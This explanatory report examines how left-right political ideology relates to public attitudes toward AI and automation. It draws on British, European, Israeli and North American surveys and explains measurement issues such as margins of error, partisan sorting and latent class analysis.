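# Left-right ideology and attitudes to automation and AI, and why the gap may widen

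## What a left-right gap in attitudes to automation is and how it is measured

Automation is the use of machines or software, such as power looms, welding robots and supermarket self-checkouts, to do work that people would otherwise do. Artificial intelligence (AI) has no agreed definition, but *How political orientation shapes attitudes to AI* (Sippy, Margetts and colleagues, 2025) uses the term broadly for computers performing complex tasks that most people would expect to need human reasoning. The two overlap, but a payroll program can automate clerical work without AI, and an AI system that flags suspicious areas on a cancer scan may not replace the radiologist.

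On economic issues, the left wants government to reduce inequality and protect workers, while the right wants to leave more to markets and private business. People on the left and right also tend to judge automation and AI differently. In Britain, the left worries more about most uses of AI. In the United States, the gap between Democrats and Republicans has changed a good deal since 2021.

A single survey can show that a gap exists. To show that the gap has changed, researchers must ask comparable samples the same question at least twice. To forecast that it will widen, they need a reason to expect left and right to keep moving apart, which a single survey can't provide even if it finds a large gap.

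### Who counts as left or right

The quickest way to find out where people stand politically is to ask them, as the European Social Survey does with a scale from 0 (left) to 10 (right). But the words mean different things to different people. *Is the left-right scale a valid measure of ideology?*, by Bauer, Barberá and colleagues, uses a 2008 German survey in which interviewers asked a similar question and then asked what respondents associated with "left" and "right". For each word, about a quarter gave no meaning, though many of them had just placed themselves on the scale. People who linked "left" with values such as equality and justice placed themselves at 4.1 on average, against 5.4 for those who thought of parties. Differences like this remained after controlling for party preference, education and income. They don't show whether the meaning people give the words affects where they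 place themselves, or whether their politics affects the meaning they give.

Value scales measure ideology without using the words "left" and "right". *Measuring values in the British electorate* proposes two dimensions, equality (left-right) and personal freedom (libertarian-authoritarian). The National Centre for Social Research (NatCen) has included scales for both in its British Social Attitudes survey since 1986, and its *Technical Details* (2026) gives the wording. The economic left-right scale has five statements: that government should redistribute income, that big business benefits owners at workers' expense, that working people don't get their fair share of the nation's wealth, that there is one law for the rich and one for the poor, and that management will always try to get the better of employees. Each answer scores from 1 (leftmost) to 5 (rightmost), and a person's score is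 the average. The libertarian-authoritarian scale works the same way, with six statements on matters such as prison sentences, the death penalty, obedience in schools and censorship. None of them concerns markets, so "libertarian" has a different meaning here than in American politics. Sippy and colleagues mix the two meanings when they suggest that libertarians might welcome AI for increasing market competition.

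The answers within each scale are consistent with one another. Cronbach's alpha, a reliability measure with a maximum of 1, was 0.82 for the economic scale in 2025 and 0.77 for the other. But every statement on the economic scale leans left and every statement on the other leans authoritarian, so a respondent who tends to agree with any statement will look both left-wing and authoritarian. If the AI question is also a statement to agree with, such as "AI will destroy jobs", the same habit will make that respondent look worried about AI, and part of the measured gap will be an artefact. Sippy and colleagues asked for ratings and let people tick items on a list, which limits the problem.

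They also cut each scale into thirds and compared the two ends. This normally gives a bigger gap than comparing the left half with the right half. It also makes "left" a relative term, because the left group is always the most left-wing third, even if the whole country drifts left.

The third measure is party support, which is the usual one in American polling. NatCen counts people as identifying with a party if they call themselves supporters, feel closer to it than to others, or would be most likely to back it at a general election. But parties are coalitions. A voter who wants both redistribution and stiffer sentences is left-wing on the economic scale and authoritarian on the other, might self-identify as right-wing because of immigration, and could plausibly support any of several parties. Police use of facial recognition, for example, appeals to authoritarian respondents in Britain,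 so a party gap on that question mixes views about order with views about economics. A gap on the economic scale does so much less. Two studies can therefore correctly report different gaps for the same country in the same year.

### Concern, regulation and trust

The size of a gap also depends on which attitude a poll measures. Worrying about AI, wanting it regulated and trusting the regulator are separate attitudes, and a person can hold one without the others. Sippy and colleagues cite American research in which conservatives tended to see AI as risky but still opposed regulatory oversight. Among their own British respondents, left and right differed over concern about AI but hardly at all over regulation. Someone may also want a strict law but expect the agency that enforces it to be weak.

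For the British question on regulation, researchers asked what would make people more comfortable with AI and offered a list of options. These included laws and regulations that prohibit certain uses, and assurance that a government regulator had found the AI acceptable. People who are already comfortable with AI have little reason to choose either option, and neither do people whom nothing would reassure, so not choosing them is weak evidence of opposition to regulation. The regulator option measures trust better than it measures support for rules, though it measures both roughly.

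For each of eight uses of AI, the same researchers asked people how beneficial they thought it was and how concerned they were about it, then subtracted the concern rating from the benefit rating to get a net benefit score between -3 and +3. Someone who rates both benefit and concern high can score zero, as can someone who rates both low.

### The gap and its margin of error

Let L be the percentage of left-wing respondents who hold some view, and R the percentage of right-wing respondents who hold it. The left-right gap is

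G = L − R

and its change between a first and a second survey is

change in G = (L₂ − L₁) − (R₂ − R₁).

If concern rises by 12 points on the left and 4 on the right, the gap, G, grows by 8 points, even though both sides have become more worried. On a question about concern, a positive G means that the left is more worried. If G moves from +10 to −10, it changes by 20 points but the two sides are as far apart as before, so "widening" has to mean that G moves further from zero.

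Surveys reach only a sample, and chance alone will shift L and R a little. With a simple random sample of 1,000 people in each group and shares near 50%, the 95% margin of error on one group's share is 3.1 points. For the gap, the two groups' sampling variances add up:

1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 / 1,000 + 0.5 × 0.5 / 1,000) ≈ 0.044, or 4.4 points.

A change in the gap involves four shares instead of two, which raises the margin of error to 6.2 points. In election polls, the margin on a candidate's lead is about twice the margin on either candidate's share, according to Pew Research Center's *5 key things to know about the margin of error*. The candidates compete for the same respondents, so a poll that overestimates one usually underestimates the other. Left-wing and right-wing respondents are separate groups with independent errors, so the margin on the gap between them is √2 times the margin on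 either group's share.

Real surveys are less precise than this, because pollsters give some respondents more weight than others to make the sample resemble the population. Statisticians call the resulting increase in variance the design effect. NatCen puts it at 1.47 for the 2025 British survey as a whole, which makes margins of error about a fifth larger. It warns that the effect varies between subgroups.

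| 95% margin, in points, for shares near 50% | 1,000 per group, simple random | 1,000 per group, design effect 1.47 | 250 per group, simple random |
|---|---|---|---|
| One group's share | 3.1 | 3.8 | 6.2 |
| The gap | 4.4 | 5.3 | 8.8 |
| Change in the gap | 6.2 | 7.5 | 12.4 |

So if the measured gap goes from 10 points to 15 between two surveys of this size, the real gap may not have changed. Several surveys that all move in the same direction are better evidence of a small change than any single pair, as Pew Research Center points out for election polls.

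The margin of error covers only chance differences in who is sampled. British Social Attitudes switched from face-to-face interviews to a mainly online questionnaire in 2020, and NatCen's *Technical details* (2024) warns that the switch may have altered who takes part and how they answer. About 44% of households responded in 2019, and 16% in 2023. The switch changes the gap, G, only if it affects the left and right differently. If it raises the share who admit a worry by five points on both sides, L and R each rise by five and G stays the same.

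### How a gap can grow when nobody changes their mind

The gap can widen without anyone changing their mind about AI if voters switch sides. Suppose a country has 100 left-wing voters, of whom 50 are concerned about AI, and 100 right-wing voters, of whom 40 are concerned. The gap is 10 points. Then 10 of the concerned right-wing voters move to the left, and 10 of the unconcerned left-wing voters move to the right. The left now has 60 concerned voters out of 100 and the right has 30, so the gap is 30 points.

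The gap can widen through sorting, in which people keep their view of the technology but change their party or ideology. Few voters are likely to switch parties because of AI, but sorting doesn't require that. If voters change sides over immigration, for example, and those who leave the side more worried about AI happen to be less worried than those who join it, the AI gap still grows.

Either conversion or generational replacement could have produced the same figures. In conversion, people keep their politics but change their view of the technology. In generational replacement, older people die and younger people with different views or politics reach voting age.

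| Route from a gap of 10 to a gap of 30 | What happens to the people involved | What a survey that re-interviews them would record |
|---|---|---|
| Sorting | 10 concerned right-wing voters and 10 unconcerned left-wing voters swap sides | 20 changes of side, no changes of view |
| Conversion | 10 left-wing voters become concerned, 10 right-wing voters stop being concerned | 20 changes of view, no changes of side |
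| Generational replacement | 10 unconcerned left-wing and 10 concerned right-wing voters die; 10 concerned left-wing and 10 unconcerned right-wing voters come of age | No changes among the survivors |

Whether the gap comes from conversion or sorting affects any forecast of it. Conversion suggests that something is changing people's minds about AI and might continue to do so. Sorting may have nothing to do with AI, and could stop or reverse when the parties next realign.

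### What repeated surveys and panels can tell apart

Most evidence on change comes from repeated cross-sections, in which researchers ask a new sample the same questions each time. In the example, all three routes move L from 50 to 60 and R from 40 to 30, so researchers cannot tell the routes apart from L and R alone.

They can still rule out some explanations. Sorting moves people between left and right but doesn't change how many are concerned in total (90 of the 200, before and after). If concern rises on the left and holds steady on the right while the groups stay the same size, some people must have changed their minds or been replaced. Birth years help to detect replacement. *Thoughts on new statistical procedures for age-period-cohort analyses* (2009) describes a test for party loyalty that checks whether 40-year-olds in 2006 resemble the 36-year-olds of 2002. If such matches recur,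 the pattern probably belongs to a generation rather than a stage of life. Only a small part of an electorate is replaced over four or five years, so a ten-point swing in that time almost certainly has another cause as well.

Downey, in *Polarization and partisan sorting*, models the link between conservative views and party in American surveys and simulates how the gap would have developed if that link had stayed constant. Conversion and sorting both tighten the link, however, so a model of this kind can wrongly attribute changes of mind to sorting.

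A panel study avoids this problem by interviewing the same people repeatedly. *Depolarization, Repolarization and Redistributive Ideological Change in Britain, 1983-2016* uses one to study attitudes to redistribution, not technology. It follows 4,636 people who answered all seven rounds of a British panel between 1991 and 2007, when Labour and Conservative supporters were growing more alike. Because the sample stays the same, replacement can't explain the convergence. It came mainly from people changing their opinions rather than their party loyalties. About 85% of the convergence disappears if opinions are held at their 1991 values and only party loyalties change, whereas most of it remains if loyalties are held fixed and opinions change.

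Evidence from American panels is more mixed. Levendusky (2009), in *On-Line Appendix for The Partisan Sort*, reports that among people whose party and ideological label came to match between 1994 and 1996, 75% had changed the label, 9% the party and 16% both. Levendusky calls all three "sorting". Yet *How Educational Attainment Moderates the Recursive Relationship Between Policy Orientations and Partisanship*, which draws on 14 American panels, finds that views on policy shape party loyalty at least as much as the reverse. These results don't justify assuming either conversion or sorting for a new issue like AI.

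People drop out of panels between rounds. The British Election Study (2024) recruits replacements to keep each round of its internet panel at roughly 30,000 people, but researchers can track individual changes only among those who answered both rounds being compared. A survey can also draw its respondents from a panel without being a panel study. Sippy and colleagues recruited respondents through the NatCen Opinion Panel, but their analysis of political orientation uses one round of answers. To trace conversion on AI, researchers would have to ask the same people the same AI questions at least twice and record their politics each time.

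## What left and right in Europe think of AI

A study by Sippy and colleagues in the British Social Attitudes report of July 2025 is the most detailed European source on how left and right differ over AI. It asked people in Britain about eight specific uses of AI. This avoids a problem with polls that ask about "AI" in general, where one respondent may picture ChatGPT and another a police camera.

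The fieldwork ran from 25 October to 24 November 2024, about four months after Labour came to power. According to NatCen's *How does the public feel about Artificial Intelligence (AI)?*, 5,650 members of a standing survey panel were invited and 3,513 answered, nearly all of them online. A 62% response rate is high, but everyone on the panel had already agreed to take surveys, so the rate doesn't account for people who never take them. The researchers included extra people with low incomes or few digital skills, and extra Black and Asian people, then weighted the answers to match the adult population.

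They then compared the most left-wing third of respondents (1,079 people) with the most right-wing third (1,078) on the economic left-right scale.

### Which uses divide left and right

The table shows each group's average net benefit score, on the scale from −3 to +3. A negative figure in the last column means the left has a less favourable view than the right.

| AI use | Left | Right | Left minus right |
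|---|---|---|---|
| Assessing welfare eligibility | −0.6 | 0.2 | −0.8 |
| Facial recognition in policing | 0.8 | 1.5 | −0.7 |
| Assessing loan repayment risk | −0.1 | 0.4 | −0.5 |
| Mental health chatbots | −0.7 | −0.4 | −0.3 |
| Detecting cancer risk from a scan | 1.3 | 1.4 | −0.1 |
| Large language models such as ChatGPT | 0.3 | 0.4 | −0.1 |
| Robotic care assistants | −0.1 | 0.0 | −0.1 |
| Driverless cars | −0.7 | −0.7 | 0.0 |

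The right is more favourable than the left to seven of the eight uses, but by only a tenth of a point in three of them. On welfare and loans, the left thinks the concerns outweigh the benefits, while the right thinks the reverse. Both think cancer detection is a good idea and driverless cars are a bad one. Opinions vary more between uses than between left and right. Left-wing respondents' scores run from 1.3 for cancer detection to −0.7 for driverless cars, a range of two points, while the widest gap between left and right is 0.8.

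Sippy and colleagues suggest that public-sector uses divide people more than consumer products do. The left-right scores fit this only partly. Loan assessment, which is mostly done by banks, has the third-largest gap, while cancer detection, which in Britain would mostly happen in the National Health Service, has almost none. In welfare, policing and lending, the software helps to decide whether to accuse someone or refuse them money. This shared feature seems to fit the scores better, though with only eight uses it's easy to find a pattern.

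The gap between left and right is widest on the use of AI to assess welfare eligibility. Only 18% of the public had heard of this use, according to the Ada Lovelace Institute's *How do people feel about AI?* (2025), which reports the same survey for the public as a whole. The rest were presumably drawing on what they already thought about benefits, claimants and the state. Unfamiliarity can't be the whole explanation, because 90% had heard of facial recognition in policing and the gap there is nearly as wide. But left and right hardly differ on large language models, which 40% had used.

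### Similar benefits, different worries

The left's low net benefit scores come mostly from high concern rather than from seeing little benefit. For example, 36% of the left and 35% of the right think mental health chatbots are beneficial, but 68% of the left are concerned about them, compared with 59% of the right.

The survey also let people tick specific benefits and concerns from a list. The table gives the left's percentage first and the right's second, with a dash where the option wasn't on the list.

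| AI use | Benefit: speed and efficiency | Concern: inaccuracy | Concern: discrimination | Concern: job loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Welfare eligibility | 49 / 55 | 43 / 28 | 23 / 8 | 50 / 38 |
| Facial recognition | 87 / 90 | 63 / 45 | 24 / 9 | 46 / 37 |
| Loan repayment | 56 / 61 | 30 / 22 | 24 / 13 | 46 / 37 |
| Mental health chatbots | 52 / 50 | 51 / 46 | 16 / 8 | 47 / 32 |
| Cancer risk | 85 / 85 | 25 / 23 | 27 / 17 | – |
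| Large language models | 57 / 56 | – | – | 48 / 37 |
| Robotic care assistants | 50 / 48 | 44 / 41 | 27 / 23 | 62 / 44 |
| Driverless cars | 35 / 30 | 46 / 40 | 28 / 23 | 60 / 47 |

With groups of this size, gaps of less than about five points could easily be due to chance, so the left and right probably don't differ over the accuracy of cancer scans or care robots. Larger gaps are common in the three columns of concerns. The left is nearly three times as likely as the right to worry that AI will discriminate in welfare decisions, and 18 points more likely to worry that facial recognition will lead to false accusations.

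Sippy and colleagues expected the right to be more likely than the left to see speed and efficiency as benefits, because the right emphasises economic growth. They found this only for welfare and loans, where the gap was only five or six points. On driverless cars, the left was five points more likely to see such a benefit.

The speed column also helps to rule out the explanation that left-wing respondents ticked more boxes in the rest of the table simply because they tick more boxes whatever the question is. If that were so, they would have ticked speed more often too, and on average they didn't.

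Of the three worries, the left-right gap is most consistent for job loss. The left is more concerned in all seven cases, by 9 to 18 points. But many right-wing respondents also worry about job loss, including 44% for care robots and 47% for driverless cars.

Worries about jobs also don't explain the overall scores well. Left and right differ most about job losses when asked about care robots, yet they give care robots almost the same net benefit score. On driverless cars, they are 13 points apart over jobs but have identical net benefit scores. The gap over discrimination matches the net benefit gap much more closely. Across the seven uses with figures for both, the sizes of the two gaps have a correlation of about 0.9, where 1 would be a perfect match. For job losses, the correlation is about −0.5. Seven cases are far too few to settle anything, but they suggest that left and right could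 move further apart over AI and jobs without moving further apart over AI as a whole.

### How much politics explains

Left-wing and right-wing people differ in age, income and much else, and any of these differences could produce a gap in attitudes to AI. Sippy and colleagues therefore ran a regression for each use of AI to estimate how much the net benefit score changes with each step along the economic left-right scale, among people with the same ethnicity, digital skills, income, age group and education. The regressions also included the libertarian-authoritarian scale, so the estimate for each scale controls for the other.

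| AI use | One point to the right | One point more authoritarian | Variation that the whole model explains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Welfare eligibility | +0.32 | +0.40 | 9% |
| Loan repayment | +0.23 | +0.21 | 5% |
| Facial recognition | +0.18 | +0.52 | 16% |
| Large language models | +0.11 | +0.15 | 4% |
| Mental health chatbots | +0.09 | +0.10 | 1% |
| Robotic care assistants | +0.09 | −0.02 (not significant) | 5% |
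| Cancer risk | +0.08 | −0.05 (not significant) | 4% |
| Driverless cars | +0.06 (not significant) | −0.17 | 4% |

The left-right difference remains after controlling for factors such as age and income for every use except driverless cars, where there was no gap to begin with. But the difference is small. Someone at 4 on the five-point scale would on average score AI in welfare decisions 0.64 higher than a similar person at 2, on a measure with a range of six points. For large language models, the difference would be 0.22.

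Other characteristics often matter as much as left-right position, or more. People with a household income above £1,500 a month, adjusted for household size, have welfare scores 0.35 higher, about the same as the difference for one point on the left-right scale. On care robots, people with basic digital skills score 0.45 higher, five times the difference for one point to the right.

The last column of the table shows how little a respondent's politics, age, income, education, ethnicity and digital skills explain their opinions. Together, these factors predict someone's opinion of mental health chatbots barely better than guessing the national average. Even for facial recognition, they leave 84% of the variation unexplained. Low figures are normal when researchers try to predict one person's answer to one question. The average views of left and right can still differ, but the two groups overlap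 heavily.

NatCen's press release, *Political attitudes shape public perceptions of artificial intelligence* (2025), describes attitudes to AI as "strongly influenced" by political values, but Sippy and colleagues, whose study it reports, call the left-right relationships relatively weak. A single survey also can't establish influence, since it only records which attitudes go together.

### Order and personal freedom

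Left and right differ nearly as much on facial recognition as on welfare, but the libertarian-authoritarian scale accounts for much of the difference on facial recognition. When the calculation includes that scale, moving one point to the right adds only 0.18 to the score for facial recognition, against 0.32 for welfare. Authoritarians give facial recognition a score of 1.6, and libertarians give it 0.7. So when a right-wing party's supporters approve of police cameras, their views about order are probably a larger part of the reason than their views about markets.

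Authoritarians are more sceptical than libertarians of some other uses. They rate driverless cars at −0.9, against −0.4 for libertarians, although left and right don't differ. They also see less benefit in care robots (−0.2 against 0.1), but that difference disappears once the regression allows for other characteristics. Sippy and colleagues conclude that people view driverless cars in much the same way whatever their politics, but in their own figures this is true only of left and right.

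Libertarians are also more likely to see AI as fast and efficient, both for large language models (62% against 50%) and for driverless cars (40% against 25%). They also worry more about discrimination, for example in cancer detection (29% against 15%). Because libertarians tick more boxes on both lists here, a general tendency to tick boxes may explain some of these differences, which it can't do for the left.

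Concern about job loss, by contrast, follows people's economic views and has little to do with their views on order. Authoritarians are slightly more worried than libertarians about facial recognition replacing police staff (44% against 38%) and slightly less worried about large language models (39% against 46%). For welfare, care robots, driverless cars and mental health chatbots, the two groups are within two points.

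### Laws and regulators

The left and right have similar views on regulating AI. Asked what would make them more comfortable with AI, 76% of the left and 70% of the right chose laws and regulations that prohibit some uses and guide the rest. Fewer chose approval by a government regulator (58% of the left and 55% of the right).

Sippy and colleagues found that both differences remained statistically significant after controls but were small. Each point further to the right lowers the odds of choosing laws by about 11%, while basic digital skills and a higher income each raise them by about 70%. The gap between libertarians and authoritarians is wider, with 77% of libertarians choosing laws compared with 67% of authoritarians.

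The researchers hadn't expected left and right to be so close. They had thought attitudes to regulation would be the easiest part to predict, because the right generally prefers less of it. One possible reason for the small gap is that people don't think of rules about AI as economic regulation. A person who favours free markets and opposes limits on shop opening hours can, without contradiction, support a law to prevent false accusations based on police cameras.

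### Concern has risen since 2022, but on which side?

The 2024 survey repeated many questions from a first round in 2022/23, and the public as a whole had become more worried. The Ada Lovelace Institute reports that the share concerned about AI in welfare decisions rose from 44% to 59%, and the share who said laws would make them more comfortable rose from 62% to 72%. Benefits outweighed concerns for five of the six uses covered in the first round, but for only three of the same six in the second.

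Perceived benefits stayed roughly level over the period while concern grew. Left and right differed in a similar way in 2024, with roughly equal perceived benefits but more concern on the left, so in one sense the whole country moved towards the left's position. Sippy and colleagues split only the 2024 answers by politics, so the figures can't show whether the left led this change or whether the gap widened. Concern may have grown equally on both sides, leaving the gap unchanged, or it may have grown more on the right, which started out calmer, and narrowed the gap.

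### Does the British pattern hold elsewhere in Europe?

British opinion on AI is a poor guide to opinion across Europe because it is unusually negative. In August 2025 YouGov polled nine Western countries and found that 38–39% of Britons had a negative view of AI and 25% a positive one. In Spain, 37% had a positive view and 21% a negative one. Two thirds of Britons expected AI to destroy more jobs than it creates. When people judged AI's effect so far on job security, negative answers exceeded positive ones by 56 points in Britain, while positive answers were slightly ahead in Italy and Spain.

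The European left may be less gloomy about AI too. The polling firm Mandate surveyed nearly 14,000 people in the United States, Britain and seven other European countries. In the US and Britain, majorities of progressive voters (up to 57%) thought AI harmful to society, while in Hungary, Poland and Spain most comparable voters gave positive or neutral answers. A commentary on the survey in Social Europe, an online magazine for progressives, concludes that left-wing hostility to AI is an Anglo-American phenomenon.

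That conclusion may be right, but it concerns hostility on the left rather than the gap between left and right. If 30% of the Polish left and 15% of the Polish right thought AI harmful, the left would be mostly unworried and the gap would still be 15 points. The commentary gives no figures for right-wing voters in these countries, so we can't use it to tell whether a gap exists there. It also has a political purpose, which is to persuade the European left not to become the party of fear.

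Several larger surveys have asked Europeans about AI, but their published results don't compare left and right. CESSDA (2026), the consortium of European social science data archives, summarises a panel study in 11 countries in which roughly 40% thought AI put their jobs at risk, and compares age groups and levels of education. The panel belongs to the European Social Survey, whose left-right question would probably let researchers compare political groups too. IE University's *European Tech Insights* (2025) found in ten countries that 71% would rather spend public money on priorities such as education and health than on AI. Spending on AI was preferred by 38% of men and 21% of women. The claim that the left across Europe sees AI as a threat to equality or workers' rights is plausible and fits the British data, but neither publication shows it, since widespread worry about jobs isn't evidence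 that the left is more worried.

English, Posthofen and colleagues compare party supporters in a YouGov paper based on almost 25,000 interviews in 12 countries, though mainly on whether they use AI. They found no consistent pattern, but where parties differed, radical-right supporters tended to use AI less. For example, 37% of supporters of the Dutch radical-right PVV never used it for work, against 30% of German Green supporters. Age may explain some of this, as Green supporters in Germany are younger than average and PVV supporters in the Netherlands are older. In Britain, where the sample was large enough for a regression, Conservative and Reform UK supporters were no more likely than others to use AI every week. Using AI is different from approving of it, but these results count against the idea that the European right is simply the pro-AI side.

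The same paper reports that majorities in every country would put effective regulation ahead of faster AI development. It doesn't split this question by party, but the totals limit how large the gap between left and right could be in some countries. In Britain, only 8% wanted AI to develop freely. If left and right each made up half the public and everyone with this view was on the right, 16% of the right would hold it and nobody on the left, so the largest possible gap is 16 points. In Romania, where 20% chose free development, the gap could reach 40 points on the same assumptions.

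### Whose regulation?

The widest set of European comparisons by ideology concerns trust in regulators. *How People Around the World View AI* (Poushter, Fagan and Corichi, 2025) asked people in 25 countries in the first half of 2025 whether they trusted various governments to regulate AI effectively. The table shows how trust in the United States to do so varied with ideology, and how trust in the European Union varied with people's opinion of a right-wing populist party.

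| Country | Trust the US: left / right | Trust the EU: like / dislike the party | Party |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spain | 21% / 45% | 50% / 65% | Vox |
| Greece | 24% / 45% | 27% / 42% | Greek Solution |
| Britain | 29% / 46% | 46% / 63% | Reform UK |
| Germany | 24% / 41% | 43% / 78% | Alternative for Germany |
| Poland | 29% / 45% | 32% / 51% | Law and Justice |
| Netherlands | 26% / 42% | 60% / 72% | Party for Freedom (PVV) |
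| Sweden | 18% / 33% | 39% / 60% | Sweden Democrats |
| France | 16% / 27% | 38% / 52% | National Rally |

These gaps are mostly larger than any in the British answers on laws, and they run in opposite directions. The right trusts American regulation more than the left does, but people who like a right-wing populist party trust European regulation less than people who dislike that party. In the Netherlands, 85% of the left trusted the EU to regulate AI, against 61% of the right. No single statement about whether the European right trusts governments to regulate AI would fit all these answers.

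Respondents were most likely expressing their general opinions of the US and the EU. In Poland, 61% of people with a favourable view of the EU trusted it on AI, compared with 17% of those with an unfavourable view. That 44-point gap is wider than any in the table. Few people know much about how the EU regulates AI, so it is easy for them to answer based on their opinion of the EU as a whole.

The interviews also asked whether people felt more concerned or more excited about AI in daily life. Poushter and colleagues compare the answers by age, sex, education, internet use and awareness of AI, but not by ideology, although they had the data. Comparing these answers by ideology would test the British pattern better than trust in regulators does.

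### Support for regulation in Spain

Miranda Olivares, Plaza-Colodro and colleagues (2026), in *Citizens’ Preferences for Artificial Intelligence Regulation in Spain*, studied support for rules more directly. In April 2025 they surveyed 1,269 people online, with quotas for sex, age and education. Respondents rated from 0 to 10 how strongly they favoured regulating AI to prevent social, economic and ethical risks. The average was 6.9, and a third answered 10.

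In the study, support for state intervention was by far the strongest predictor of support for regulation. An index measured this support with questions about guaranteeing people a livelihood, limiting climate change even if that slows growth, and controlling rents. The index's coefficient was 13 times its standard error, while no other predictor's reached four times. Where people placed themselves between left and right had no significant relationship with their support for regulation, but the regression already accounted for their views on state intervention, so this doesn't show that ideology is irrelevant.

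Views about the state are a large part of what makes people left-wing or right-wing. A regression that controls for those views can show only whether calling oneself left or right predicts anything more, and in Spain it didn't. That isn't evidence that left and right agree. The British economic scale is more like the Spanish index than like Spanish self-placement, because it is also built from opinions about what governments and businesses should do. On this reading the two countries look fairly similar. In both, economic views go with support for regulating AI, though more strongly in Spain.

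It is hard to say how much more strongly, because the Spanish survey's question format probably inflates the result. The AI question and the three questions in the index have the same introduction and scale, from "totally opposed" to "totally in favor". Anyone who tends to favour whatever policy the interviewer proposes, or to pick 10, will score high on both. The British researchers measured economic ideology separately from their questions about AI and used a different format, which is one reason to expect weaker relationships there.

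The study is less reliable on authoritarianism. Miranda Olivares and colleagues found slightly lower support for AI regulation among people who thought that an authoritarian government could sometimes be preferable to a democratic one. But when the Spanish researchers sorted people into opponents, neutrals and supporters of regulation, authoritarianism no longer made a significant difference. Sippy and colleagues also found British authoritarians less likely to choose laws (67% against 77%), so the two results are in the same direction, although the Spanish researchers present them as opposites. The two studies measure different things, since a British respondent can score high on the authoritarian scale by supporting the death penalty and obedience in schools without wanting to abolish elections.

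People who thought the EU's values were close to their own also supported regulation more, while trust in Spain's parliament made no difference. Spanish respondents may have been thinking of European law when they heard "regulation", since the EU had passed its AI Act by then. Support for AI rules in EU countries may therefore partly reflect the same feelings about Brussels that dominate the answers on trust.

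### When the left prefers the machine

A study from Israel found the left more favourable to AI than the right. *Political ideology shapes support for the use of AI in policy-making* (Gur, Hameiri and Maaravi, 2024) surveyed 703 Jewish Israelis between 3 and 5 April 2023 about using AI to help make government decisions. On a scale from 1 to 6, support averaged 3.14 among people on the left and in the centre and 2.85 among people on the right. People on the right were also more afraid that AI in government would harm them or their families (3.32 against 2.94).

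The researchers had predicted this, partly because earlier research found people on the left more open to new things and people on the right more averse to uncertainty. But that probably isn't the whole explanation, because the British left is not keener on AI than the British right.

Another possible explanation is the timing. Israel's right-wing government was trying to weaken the courts and faced large protests. On a scale of warmth from 0 to 100, the centre-left group gave the government 12 and the right gave it 49. Respondents who feared the government's decisions may have thought that an algorithm was unlikely to do worse. The data support this a little, since people in the centre-left group who felt unable to influence politics were somewhat more favourable to AI, even after allowing for how useful and legitimate they thought it was.

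Gur and colleagues mention American research that points to the same logic. It found that people on the left supported police use of AI more than people on the right did, perhaps because they thought officers were more biased than the software would be. The British left was less supportive of facial recognition than the right, but British respondents may have seen the cameras as an addition to the police, while the Americans saw AI as a check on them.

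There are good reasons to be cautious about the Israeli result. The survey had few left-wing respondents, so the researchers merged them with the centre, and the merged group was larger than the right. Left and right in Israel also have more to do with security and the conflict with the Palestinians than with redistribution. Both averages were below the midpoint of 3.5, so neither group was enthusiastic. The questions were about government decisions, so they didn't measure how Israelis felt about AI at work.

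Still, the study shows that the left isn't necessarily more worried than the right. Its opinion of AI in government may depend on who would otherwise make the decisions, which changes with elections. Repeating the Israeli questions under a centre-left government would be a fairly cheap way to test this.

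## Beliefs about who gains and who loses from AI

People who want to protect workers have reason to oppose AI that replaces workers and to welcome AI that makes them more productive and better paid. The policies people support usually depend on both their ideology and their beliefs about whether AI replaces or assists workers and whether it raises or lowers wages and prices. Political scientists call these causal beliefs.

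Economic theory is consistent with several beliefs about who gains and who loses from AI, since AI could create jobs at some firms and destroy them at others. Magistro, Loewen and colleagues, in *Automation and AI Research Project*, set out the mechanism while planning an experiment. A firm that automates gets more output from each worker, so it can cut its prices and sell more. Whether it then needs more workers or fewer depends on how much more it sells. Suppose 100 workers make 10 phones each, and new software raises that to 15. If the lower price lifts sales from 1,000 phones to 1,800, the firm needs 120 workers. If sales rise only to 1,200, it needs 80. A firm with little competition may keep its prices unchanged, sell the same 1,000 phones and need only 67 workers. Even if total employment grows, the new jobs may go to data scientists while assembly workers lose theirs.

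### How to find types of belief

Borwein, Magistro and colleagues (2026), in *The Potential for Political Backlash Against AI*, studied which of these theories people hold. They used a YouGov survey of 6,056 Americans and Canadians from November 2023, a year after ChatGPT came out. The questions covered whether AI would complement or replace workers and how it would affect wages, hiring and prices.

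The researchers then used latent class analysis, a method for finding groups of people who give similar sets of answers. It assumes that the public contains a few types of people, that researchers can't observe anyone's type directly, and that the probability of a person giving each answer depends on their type.

Here is an invented example with two questions. Half the public says AI will replace workers, and half says it will lower wages. If the two answers were unrelated, 25% of people would give both. Suppose 34% do. Two types of equal size would explain this: people of type A give each answer with a probability of 80%, and people of type B with a probability of 20%. The share giving both answers is then

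0.5 × 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.34.

The real calculation has the same form, with more types and more questions:

P(a set of answers) = Σₖ πₖ × p₁ₖ × p₂ₖ × … × pⱼₖ,

where πₖ is the share of the public in type k, and p₁ₖ is the probability that someone of that type gives the observed answer to question 1. Multiplying the probabilities assumes that answers are unrelated among people of the same type. The software starts with a guess at all these numbers and works out how likely each respondent is to belong to each type. It uses those likelihoods to improve the guess, and repeats the process until the fit stops improving.

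Each respondent has a probability of belonging to each type. In the example, someone who gives both answers has a 94% chance of being type A (0.32 divided by 0.34). Someone who gives only one of them is equally likely to be either type, and the researchers would need to ask more questions to tell which.

Researchers also have to decide how many types to allow, usually by trying several numbers and picking one that fits the data well without making the model too complicated. Different questions can produce different types. *Whose AI?*, for example, applied the same method to 2,700 Americans' views of AI's risks and benefits and found five segments, including one that saw high risks and high benefits and another that saw little of either. Any set of types summarises the answers to one questionnaire, and people may not recognise themselves as members of a group.

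### Substituters and Complementers

Borwein and colleagues found four types. The table describes the two with the clearest views, drawing on accounts by members of the team.

| | Substituters | Complementers |
|---|---|---|
| What AI does to workers | Replaces them | Adds to their skills |
| Wages and prices | Lower wages, more inequality, harm to consumers | Higher wages, lower prices |
| Size | Slightly larger group | Slightly smaller group |
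| Party lean in the US, 2023 | Republican | Democratic |
| Policies | Immigration restrictions, taxes on automation, heavy regulation of AI | Retraining, education, social insurance |

The remaining types are Skeptics and Uncertains. *Mapping the Mindsets* (Magistro, 2026) describes Skeptics as highly doubtful of AI's promised effects and Uncertains as unsure what the effects will be. But the Russell Sage Foundation's *Tracking Americans’ Causal Beliefs about A.I. in the Workplace*, which summarizes follow-up research, describes Skeptics as people who "lack decisive views". The difference matters for forecasts because a party can probably win over people with no firm view more easily than people who have heard the promises and don't believe them.

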